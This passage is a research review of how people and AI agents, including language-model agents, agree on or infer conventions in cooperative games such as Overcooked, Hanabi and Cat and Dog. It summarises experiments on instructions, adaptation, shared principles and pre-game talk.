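Guan and colleagues call each agreed list a "convention", but much of it is an ordinary task plan. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the cook beside the serving point should deliver because the walk is shorter, and two strangers could each work this out from the layout. A true convention would settle something arbitrary, such as who uses the left pot in a symmetrical kitchen or which way to go round a ring.

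People can also divide the work without discussing it. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played the game with a capable AI increasingly took over the deliveries and left the onions to the AI. Their total score did not change noticeably, probably because the AI could do most of the work by itself. It would have been hard to tell from those scores whether a person and the AI had agreed on roles.

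The lists also omit a good deal, such as who gives way when the cooks meet in a narrow passage and what the AI should do if the person takes an onion meant for someone else. In Counter Circle, where a long counter leaves little room to pass, these adjustments may matter as much as the division of labour. The people in the experiment presumably worked them out while playing.

An agreement can settle more in newer versions of the game. OvercookedV2 hides some information from each player and includes tasks in which partners must develop a way of signalling as they play. One kitchen in *NestRL* (2026) has six recipes, but each partner can prepare only two. A partner who could talk could name those two in one sentence, but an agent that cannot talk has to work them out from what its partner picks up.

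### Later experiments with talk

No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between people who can agree a plan with an AI before this game and people who cannot. The closest studies mostly let people and the AI talk during play, with mixed results.

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) invited 60 volunteers to play a faster version of Overcooked, in which they could speak or type to the AI at any time. Their agent uses a large language model to interpret what people want, a smaller one to choose the next job, and fixed scripts to move. It averaged 116 points across four kitchens, compared with 81 for a version with only the small model and 69 for one with only the large model. All three could take instructions, so the study does not show how much talking helped. But it suggests that understanding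 an instruction is of little use if the response comes too late. The large model alone took about four seconds to choose a job after a command, and often let the food burn.

The agent with only the small model had a different fault. When the researchers asked it at the start of a game for a soup that appeared just once on the order list, it understood the request but kept making that soup after the order had gone. An agent could also keep following a plan agreed before a round after the plan has stopped applying.

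Talking can also make a team worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI driven by a language model in a real-time shared task, and found that teams performed worse when the person and the AI both sent messages. Most participants thought talking added to their workload. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compared four levels of talkativeness in an AI partner. People increasingly preferred a partner that offered active support as the kitchens became harder, but in easy kitchens, frequent advice annoyed them and lowered performance.

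These findings don't contradict HAPLAN's, because a conversation before the round doesn't distract players from cooking the way a message in the middle of a fast game does. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, where two-way messages worked best, players also sent them before they acted. If anything, the kitchen studies suggest settling as much as possible in advance and keeping talk during the task short.

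There is better evidence that revising an AI's behaviour between rounds helps. Paleja and colleagues had 50 people play repeated rounds, and let some of them edit the AI's decision rules after each one. Those teams developed further than teams whose AI had the same kind of readable rules but couldn't be edited. AIs with rules that people could neither read nor edit still performed better, apparently because they are easier to train. All of the AIs did worse than a simple collaborative strategy that the researchers had written by hand, and an agreement can't make an AI carry out a strategy it isn't capable of.

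Current language models may be better at making a plan than at coordinating once it breaks down. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) tested 13 models as cooking partners on 30 tasks. The models were good at interpreting goals but had serious weaknesses in active collaboration and in adapting as the work went on.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, made the comparison that HAPLAN lacks, but in a different game. They had 126 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, with an AI based on GPT-5.2. Some chatted with it before every round and others only before the first round of each series. Cooperation was high, and at first it was comparable to cooperation between people. The players' interests conflict in that game, so they are tempted to break promises in a way that two cooks with a shared score are not, but the same design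 would work in a kitchen game. Papineni, in *Recipe for Trust*, announces a study in which people do structured planning with a language-model teammate before a game and talk with it during play, but gives no results.

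## The card game Hanabi: telling a partner the convention or learning it from play

In the kitchen game, much of what people agreed with HAPLAN was an ordinary plan they could have worked out from the layout. Hanabi depends more on conventions, because competent players can give the same hint different meanings. Some use colour hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "keep this card", so that a partner doesn't discard the last copy of a card the team needs. Others do the reverse. Either system works if both partners use it, but a player who mistakes one system for the other will play cards that don't fit and lose lives.

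A person and an AI can come to share a Hanabi convention if one of them states it before the game or if the AI learns it from how people play.

### Training an agent to follow a sentence

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a one-sentence instruction to choose which convention an agent learns. Their method, instructRL, combines ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, with a language model that nudges the agent towards moves that fit the instruction.

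The language model reads the instruction, a short description of the situation and a possible move, and rates how well the move fits. A formula turns these ratings into a probability for each move, p(a), called a prior. During training, the agent picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a).

Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the points it will earn from now on if it makes move a, and λ sets how much weight the instruction gets. A second version of the method, which uses the PPO training algorithm, maximises the expected score minus λ times a measure of how far the agent's policy has moved from the prior.

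The prior has the most influence when several moves have the same Q-value. Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can leave such ties unbroken, but here the sentence breaks them.

### A small game with five balls

Hu and Sadigh first tested the method on a game they call Say-Select. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob. Some are worth 1 point and the others are worth −1, but only Alice can see which. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table and is worth −1 from then on.

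People would probably have Alice give the number of a good ball and Bob pick up that ball. When no good balls are left, Alice repeats her last number and Bob ends the game. But a code in which "1" means ball 4 would work just as well. There are 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, not counting the choice of a signal for stopping. When Hu and Sadigh trained Alice and Bob without an instruction, separate runs produced different codes, each of which worked perfectly for the pair that had learned it.

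They then gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and set λ to 0.25. Suppose Alice says "5", and the language model gives ball 5 a probability of 0.6 and each of Bob's other five options, including quitting, a probability of 0.08. The instruction then gives ball 5 an advantage of 0.25 × ln(0.6/0.08), or about 0.5 points. Early in training, Bob has not yet learned to prefer any ball, so this is enough to make him take ball 5. Alice, who has no instruction, learns that he takes whichever ball she names.

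Suppose ball 5 was the last good one and Alice says "5" again. The language model receives only her latest number, so it still favours ball 5. But Bob remembers her last two numbers and has learned that picking up a ball after a repeated number loses 1 point, while quitting loses nothing. That difference outweighs the 0.5 points from the instruction, so he quits. If λ were three times as large, the instruction would outweigh the loss and he would pick up the bad ball.

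All ten training runs with the instruction produced the natural code. The language model could not have played the game alone because it was too weak to work out when Bob should quit.

### People who knew the instruction and people who did not

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for the colour system and one for the rank system. The colour instruction told the agent to play the cards its partner had pointed out by colour, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to 3,852 questions about which moves fitted each instruction. It was given only the partner's last move, not the rules or the rest of the table.

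Training started from a level-1 off-belief agent, which uses no conventions, and ran for 250,000 updates, each on a batch of 128 games. The finished agents averaged 23.78 points with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the rank instruction when they played with copies of themselves. An agent trained the same way without an instruction averaged 23.96, so following a chosen convention had almost no effect on the score.

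The language model didn't have to interpret the sentence perfectly. With a simpler wording, it answered about 3 percent of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents played almost as well with the original agents as the original agents played with each other. Randomly reversing 10 to 15 percent of the answers did no noticeable harm either. In Cat and Dog, every misreading of the light loses points. An agent in training can learn from its score that a reading doesn't work and correct it before it plays with a new partner.

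Ten people then each played three games in random order: one with the uninstructed agent, one with an instructed agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. A team that lost all its lives scored 0, so the last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average when the team survived |
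|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction unseen | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction read | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Reading the instruction raised the average score by 11 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference. Nearly all of the gain came from losing fewer games. Teams that survived scored about 20 whether or not the person knew the convention.

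In this experiment, the person received the briefing, not the AI. People could change how they played after reading a couple of sentences. The agent had learned its convention during training and would have needed another training run to switch to one that a particular player preferred.

### Separating the rules from the partner

If nobody states a convention, the AI has to learn it from play. The Stanford AI Lab's blog post described an agent that does this faster by keeping what it knows about the task apart from what it knows about the partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, give the details. The probability that the agent makes move a in situation s with partner i is proportional to

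g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z),

where g is the task module, which all partners share, and hᵢ is the module for partner i. The task module passes a summary of the situation, z, to the partner module.

Many pairs of modules could produce the same behaviour, so training needs an extra constraint to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of each partner. Shih and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the distance between g and the agent's average behaviour across all its training partners. The task module therefore learns the behaviour the agent uses with every partner, leaving the partner modules to learn what varies.

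Suppose two players score only if they both pull lever 2 or both pull lever 4. If half the training partners prefer each, the task module gives those two levers a probability of one half each and the others zero. With a new partner, the agent starts with a blank partner module but does not try levers 1 and 3. After one failure with lever 2, it has good reason to try lever 4. If only one lever earns points, the task module picks it immediately.

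People seem to carry conventions over to new tasks in a similar way. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play a version of this lever game in separate rooms, with no way to talk. The pairs had five tries at three problems, then moved on to three new ones. They immediately did much better on a new problem that had the same two good levers as an earlier one than on a problem with a different pair of good levers.

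The modular agent also adapted faster than the alternatives in a small version of Hanabi with one colour and a maximum score of 5. But the model behind its design assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. In full Hanabi, a partner who uses a red hint to mean "play" probably uses a blue one that way too. One sentence about colour hints covers all those situations, while an agent that strictly followed that assumption would have to learn each one separately.

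### How many games adaptation takes

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured adaptation in the full two-player game. They took agents that had finished training, paired each with five unfamiliar partners whose behaviour stayed fixed, and let the agents go on learning. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up how far each game falls short of the best possible score:

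R = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where T is the number of games, C* is the best score, usually set at 25, and C₁ to C_T are the scores achieved. An agent that scores 10 in each of its first 1,000 games and 20 in each of the next 1,000 has a regret of 15,000 + 5,000 = 20,000 points, or 10 per game. The measure therefore counts both a poor start and slow improvement.

Every method needed millions of games to adapt well, or at least thousands with careful tuning. At ten seconds a move, a two-player game of about 65 moves takes 11 minutes, so 20,000 games would take a person 150 days of nonstop play.

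Methods designed for unfamiliar partners had no clear advantage here. Off-belief learning usually adapted no faster than independent Q-learning, a simple method where each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. With the most varied set of partners, the two methods started at the same level. Independent Q-learning was ahead after about 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it only after about 200,000. Adding other-play, another method for unfamiliar partners, to two self-play methods made them adapt less well.

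A policy that works well with strangers therefore isn't necessarily a good starting point for learning about one of them. However, Nekoei and colleagues tested agents that continued their ordinary training, with no special mechanism for fast adaptation. Their results don't rule out faster methods, such as the separate modules of Shih and colleagues, but those have only been shown to work in much smaller games.

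### Learning from records of human games

An agent can also study a community's conventions before it meets any of its members. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a public test of how well agents do this. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players in these games followed the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that people combine in different ways.

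Dizdarević and colleagues used these games to build human proxies for the test. They first trained networks to predict the move a person would make. These networks played poorly in situations that were rare in the records, and copies of the three-player networks lost all their lives in 66 to 76 percent of games. The researchers then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. After that, the proxies lost fewer than 0.4 percent of games. In two-player games, their most likely move matched the person's in 63 percent of positions they had not seen before, and the person's move was among their top two in 82 percent. The researchers have not yet checked the proxies against real partners.

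Entrants can't download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with them through a website. For training, they may use 3,079 of the human games, a number kept small to encourage methods that learn from little data. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) notes that the challenge selected only games in which the players scored at least 13 points and didn't lose all their lives. The two-player games average 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in a separate collection from the same website. An agent that learns from the released games therefore sees very few of the misunderstandings it will have to recover from.

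The table gives average scores with the proxies. For "best response", the researchers trained an imitator on human games and then trained an agent to score well with it.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | Released set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
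| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play | Released set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | Released set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players, an off-belief agent that had never seen a human game beat every agent that had learned from the released set. An agent that learns from human games can do better if it has enough of them. Using the full set, the best-response agent scored 22.59 (last row), close to the 22.76 that the proxies score with each other. This method overtakes off-belief learning somewhere between 1,858 and about 100,000 games.

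The off-belief agent's score is also higher than the 16.76 that Hu and colleagues reported with their own human proxy in 2021, but scores with different proxies aren't directly comparable. The newer proxies had extra training to make them robust, and they take their partner's earlier moves into account, so they may be easier to play with.

The documentation for the AH2AC2 challenge points to a public leaderboard for new entries. No later paper appears to have reported a score on it.

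### An agent that tests its partner

Most adaptive agents follow whatever convention the partner already uses. This loses points if the partner knows a better convention and would have switched to it. Two adaptive partners can also deadlock, each waiting for the other to commit.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained an agent to find out what its partner can do. They first produced a population of self-play agents, each with one fixed convention. They paired every agent with every other, grouped agents that had similar results with the same partners, and treated each group as one convention. They then trained followers that could each adapt to several, but not all, of the conventions. The ConventionPlay agent trained with both kinds of partner. It learned to try a high-value convention first, lead if the partner followed, and give way if the partner didn't.

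Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent on a game of matching actions over 20 rounds, a task in which two agents meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated factory where partners divide up the work. The table gives results as percentages of a reference score, for the versions in which every convention had a different value. It compares the more successful form of ConventionPlay with the best of seven rivals in each column.

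| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Factory | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The advantage with adaptive partners was largest in the factory, where most rivals fell into the deadlock. Sriraman and colleagues report an overall gain of 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5 percent with fixed partners. But the loss with fixed partners was larger in a version of the factory where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, while the best rival scored 81.3.

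The loss comes from the time spent testing. In the matching game, when the partner always used the worst convention, the agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds, while most rivals settled within one to three. That delay is tolerable over 20 rounds. When all conventions were equally good, testing usually gained little.

Nobody appears to have tried ConventionPlay on Hanabi. Tests would be riskier there because the team can lose one of its three lives through a misunderstanding. The method also has to discover the possible conventions in advance, and Hanabi has far more of them than the tasks in these experiments. Sriraman and colleagues leave larger sets of conventions for future work.

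### What each route costs

Stating a convention takes the partners very little effort, but developers must first train an agent to follow it. Hu and Sadigh's method needs a separate training run for each instruction, after which any number of people can read the instruction and play. Developers could train one agent for each common system of conventions and let people choose. That would be easy with two systems, but covering every combination of ten independent two-way choices would require 1,024 agents, unless a single agent learned to take the instruction as an input.

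When an AI learns a convention by playing with a new partner, the pair loses points while it learns. This takes a handful of rounds in small tasks, but in full Hanabi it can take far more games than any person would play. Studying a community's records beforehand avoids this problem, but only if the community has left enough of them.

The two routes also suit different partners. A stated convention works from the first move, but someone must be able to put it into words. Experienced players can often do this, as can developers who have studied their agents. Shih and colleagues mention a trained Hanabi agent that used a red or yellow hint to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a strange rule but easy to explain. The same agent may have had other habits that nobody noticed. An AI that learns from play can pick up such habits, as long as its partner keeps to them while it learns.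 ConventionPlay relaxes that condition for partners who can switch between conventions already in its repertoire.

### Instructions without retraining

Hu and Sadigh also tried giving an instruction to an agent that had finished training. They added the language model's preferences to the uninstructed agent's choices and paired it with the agents that had trained on the same instructions. At the best setting, scores rose from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agent and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agent. These gains closed less than a tenth of the gap to the scores of two agents trained on the same instruction. With the preferences added, the agent also played worse with copies of itself. Its estimates of each move's value were probably still based on the old conventions, which would explain why adding a preference for certain moves helped so little.

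A language-model agent can read a new convention just before a game. In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, adding a description of the H-group conventions to DeepSeek-R1's instructions raised its two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91. Its median score was still 0, so it lost at least half of its games and averaged about 20 or more in the rest. With three players, the description made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 still beat every other agent there that had trained on the released games or on no games at all. The researchers ran only 100 games with it.

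Using written advice takes more than understanding it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. They compared a bare description of the game with a fuller one that added strategy advice, a list of what each player could deduce, and instructions to reason step by step. Models trained to reason before answering generally did better with the fuller version. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average. Nearly all the other models did worse, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points. The best average scores were between 15 and 18, even though teams that ran out of lives kept their points.

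Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on Hanabi games, which improved its scores by up to 156 percent and brought it within three points of o4-mini, a much stronger model. Their experiment shows how well models use general advice rather than a convention that two partners have agreed on.

Language models can therefore respond to an instruction without being retrained, but the models in these tests often could not use the instruction to play reliably. They date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better. A direct test would pair a current model with the colour agent and count how many games the team loses with and without giving the model the sentence about colour hints that Hu and Sadigh's players read.

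## Language-model agents that share general principles but no agreement

A language-model agent can read an instruction just before a task, so developers who want their agents to work with unfamiliar partners could all give them the same text. The developers don't know which tasks or partners their agents will meet, so the text couldn't cover the task itself, but it could explain how to act without a prior agreement. Hayler and colleagues first measured how well language models coordinate without such a text, then tried giving them one.

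### Agents, games and scores

The study compared two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules of a game, its own role and what has happened so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role. Both kinds received instructions to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. The code agents also received a warning that incompatible conventions and arbitrary choices of role often cause failures.

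The cross-play score of agents i and j averages the two ways of assigning the roles:

½ [J(i as Alice, j as Bob) + J(j as Alice, i as Bob)],

where J is the expected joint reward.

Cat and Dog is one of nine small games. Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats it for ten rounds, with levers in place of the animals, so a code can develop during play. In a harder version, Alice presses a button without knowing which signal Bob will see. In Tiny Hanabi, one player's move can reveal a card to the other, and only one code earns the top score. A modified Tiny Hanabi has two equally good codes and a safe move.

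Two games require partners to take different roles. In Narrow Tunnel, they must pass each other where only one fits, a problem based on a video of two Waymo cars yielding to each other. In Brittle Bridge, both must cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn. The last two games require partners to make matching choices. In one they choose from a grid of payoffs, and in the other from five levers that each player sees numbered differently.

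Hayler and colleagues argue that agents should almost never fail in games this simple. By that standard, text agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 did badly in seven of the nine games, even when their partners were copies of themselves.

### Two "natural" meanings for one light

In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither meaning of the light was better than the other and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It still turned the light on for a cat, aiming for the full 10 and reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention, with the light as a kind of warning, and guessed dog without considering quitting.

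Gemini always used the same code, so it did well with copies of itself. Other models were less consistent. The researchers asked each model 100 times what it would do in a given position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for either animal, which gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall as Alice and quit as Bob if they saw a signal, which is the best policy with a stranger.

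The wall guarantees 5 points, but most pairs of different models earned less. In a later test with four models, the published scores for pairs of different models average 2.9. Code agents did worse, with their programs averaging 9.75 with themselves but −0.5 with programs by other models. Many of them tried to derive a code from the order of the words. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat, while others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so "off" meant cat.

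The same thing happened with roles. In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT's controls the one heading left, both players wait.

### Wording, reasoning and newer models

Rewording the game changed how the agents played, though it shouldn't have, because the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small models removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also became more likely to quit as Alice, especially when the rules were in German. Translation can reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

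Knowing who the partner was didn't help either. An agent that learns it is playing with an identical copy could use whatever code it finds natural and expect the copy to do the same. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Most models acted as if they had a natural convention, but they didn't follow one consistently.

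More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more chances to wrongly infer a shared convention. Claude Opus 5 improved, going from removing the wall in none of its games at low effort to removing it in 74 percent at high effort. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6 to 11 percent of games, far less often than GPT-5.2.

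The wording of a game can also give strangers a convention they never agreed on. In the modified Tiny Hanabi, programs written by different models mostly settled on move A for card 1 and move C for card 2, and averaged 9.5 out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe move. Economists call a choice that stands out like this a focal point. But the original Tiny Hanabi rewards the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs followed the payoffs there and others followed alphabetical order, and they averaged 6.5.

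In another game built around this conflict, one lever pays slightly more and another has a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment. People would have to guess which kind of partner they had. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, warns that coordination may fail when different things stand out to the players and they can say little to each other.

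### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles that independent developers would all add to their agents' instructions. The first version, which they wrote by hand, tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It gives two tests: whether a different, equivalent signalling code could replace the one being used, and whether players in the same position could swap roles.

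With this text, every pairing of the four models in the later Cat and Dog test scored exactly 5. The researchers also gave the agents worked examples of good coordination from three other games. Across all 16 pairings, scores average 3.3 with neither, 4.3 with the examples and 5 with the principles. Each pairing played only five games, so the apparent benefit of the examples could be due to chance.

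The table shows how often text agents failed when playing with copies of themselves, across all nine games. A failure is a score at or below a set threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: no principles | With principles | GPT-5.2: no principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
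| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, modified | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matching choices in a grid | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Matching levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures fell in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Some of the changes are tiny, since each rate comes from 50 or 100 plays, and 4 percent of 50 is only two plays. Failure rates also don't show how severe the failures were. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate doubled, but its average score rose from −150 to −16. Without the principles, the bridge sometimes collapsed, at a penalty of 1,000 points. With them, both agents waited for the other to go first, which wasted turns but lost far fewer points.

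Code agents benefited less from the principles. Their average score with programs written by other models rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog, and the principles led them to choose the lever with the higher reward over the one with the red arrow. In most other games, the gap between self-play and cross-play stayed about as wide. The programs changed in response to the principles but rarely handled unusual situations.

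### Searching for better principles

The researchers then automated the search for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed edits to a candidate, such as adding, removing or rewording a point. A separate critic revised programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast so that they complied with the candidate, and the revised programs played Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge together. The search kept a candidate unless another did at least as well in both games and better in one.

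After 20 rounds of edits, the winning text was about a third as long as the handwritten one. It instructs agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable if the partner read the situation in any of several plausible ways, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one specific unstated reason. Although the search used only code agents, the text also helped Grok as a text agent, more than the handwritten text did. Programs written by different models did modestly better with each other, but separate programs written by the same model did not.

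Neither text raised language-model agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Most failures occurred because the agents made different assumptions about hints. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out two 1s in GPT-5.2's hand. One was playable, and the other duplicated a card already on the table. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never point out a useless card, so it played the duplicate and lost the team's only life. An agent can't tell from general advice about arbitrary conventions which ones its partner is using.

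### The cost of distrusting conventions

An agent that distrusts every arbitrary convention refuses to form useful ones. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok averaged 96 points out of 100 without the principles and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the principles, both scored exactly 50, because Alice gave up points to reveal the lever in all ten rounds. The agents played with copies of themselves, which makes a code easier to establish, but even strangers could do better than 50. If Alice keeps to one code and Bob quits in the first round while he learns it, they score 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points.

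The principles can also break a convention that already works. In the modified Tiny Hanabi, where programs written by different models had averaged 9.5, the handwritten text lowered the average to 7.1, which is less than the safe move earns.

Hayler and colleagues prefer too little coordination to too much, because brittle conventions can fail catastrophically. This is reasonable for a single game of Cat and Dog, where a misunderstanding loses far more points than using the wall, but much less convincing over ten rounds, where refusing to learn loses about 40 points and the partners can learn something from their first misunderstanding. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness, since an agent that interprets its partner's past moves as random will ignore a code they have developed.

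### What one sentence would add

A coordination-friendly definition belongs close to a shared learning rule on the scale from no agreement to a shared convention, since it contains nothing about lights or cats. With it, partners secure 5 points in Cat and Dog, but they need to know what the light means to get the other 5.

If the two agents could exchange one sentence, "light on means cat" would settle the code, and "I'll cross first" would settle the roles in Brittle Bridge. A sentence would also help when the partners can't name a code in advance. In the version of Ad-Hoc Conventions with hidden signals, neither player knows at first which button produces which signal, and they must learn this as they play. Gemini's program has Alice signal from the first round while Bob watches. Grok's has her press the buttons in a fixed order for two rounds, whatever the lever, before she starts to signal.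 Either method works if both partners use it, and Bob could learn from one sentence which to expect.

The handwritten principles might interfere with such an agreement. Even after both agents have accepted "light on means cat", an equivalent code could still replace it, so an agent that applied the first test literally would reject the agreed code. The automatically found text warns only against relying on an *unstated* reason, so agents following it could use a code they had stated. No study appears to have tested either text with agents that can talk, or to have let language models exchange a sentence before playing Cat and Dog, though several recent experiments have let them talk before or during other games.

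### Talking before a choice of roles

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic problem from computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. To escape this deadlock, some of them must act differently from the others.

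All five philosophers were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and acted at the same time. The researchers varied what the copies could say to each other and what their instructions contained, and ran 20 or 30 games per condition.

| What the agents had | Games with a deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the rules | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
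| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| A rule for which fork each one takes first | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages barely helped because the agents all sent their messages at once and had no chance to resolve clashing plans before acting. Three rounds were enough to settle who would do what, but they required four to five times as many calls to the model. The general advice prevented deadlock nearly as well. The specific rule, under which alternate philosophers start with opposite forks, needed no conversation and produced about a quarter more meals than the advice. A task-specific convention therefore helped here even though general principles already avoided most failures.

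With three rounds of messages, agents took the action they had announced 76 percent of the time. If Alice followed "light on means cat" only that often and Bob always read the light as agreed, they would average 5.2 points, barely more than the wall guarantees. The comparison is rough because some agents may have had good reason to change their plans after hearing from their neighbours.

### Talking without a common frame of reference

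Agents can also talk at length without noticing that they are using different conventions. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent in a pair its own copy of a maze with about half the squares hidden. The agents had to find a route by talking and agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both halves of the map.

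In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. Neither had stated which order it was using. The mistake didn't show up at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

A good opening message prevented much of this trouble. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining the coordinates, describing its half of the maze and asking for the missing squares. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model took over, and this still raised the score substantially. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. The opening message fixed a convention and also passed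 on part of the map, but it couldn't have supplied the route because o3 had seen only its own half.

### Reassurance and predictability

Other experiments used games where the best joint outcome is obvious and the players only need to trust each other to aim for it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a Stag Hunt, in which a risky choice gives the highest payoff if everyone makes it. A one-word message beforehand raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent among four different models, and from 52.2 to 100 percent in groups of two pairs of related models. These results are close to the 91 percent that Ellingsen and Östling report for people who could both announce their intentions. One word was enough because the agents could all make the same choice and didn't need to agree on an arbitrary code.

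Talk is less dependable when interests conflict. Madmoun and Lahlou found that in a game where agents paid into a common pot and could punish each other, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128, because agents that promised to cooperate became targets. When the pot paid a higher return, contributions reached 100 percent and earnings rose slightly. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), cooperation in a Stag Hunt fell to 27 percent for one model when a cooperative agent could talk with a selfish one. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that copies of Llama 4 Maverick playing Battle of the Sexes got slightly worse at coordinating over the rounds when they could talk, and modestly better when they could not.

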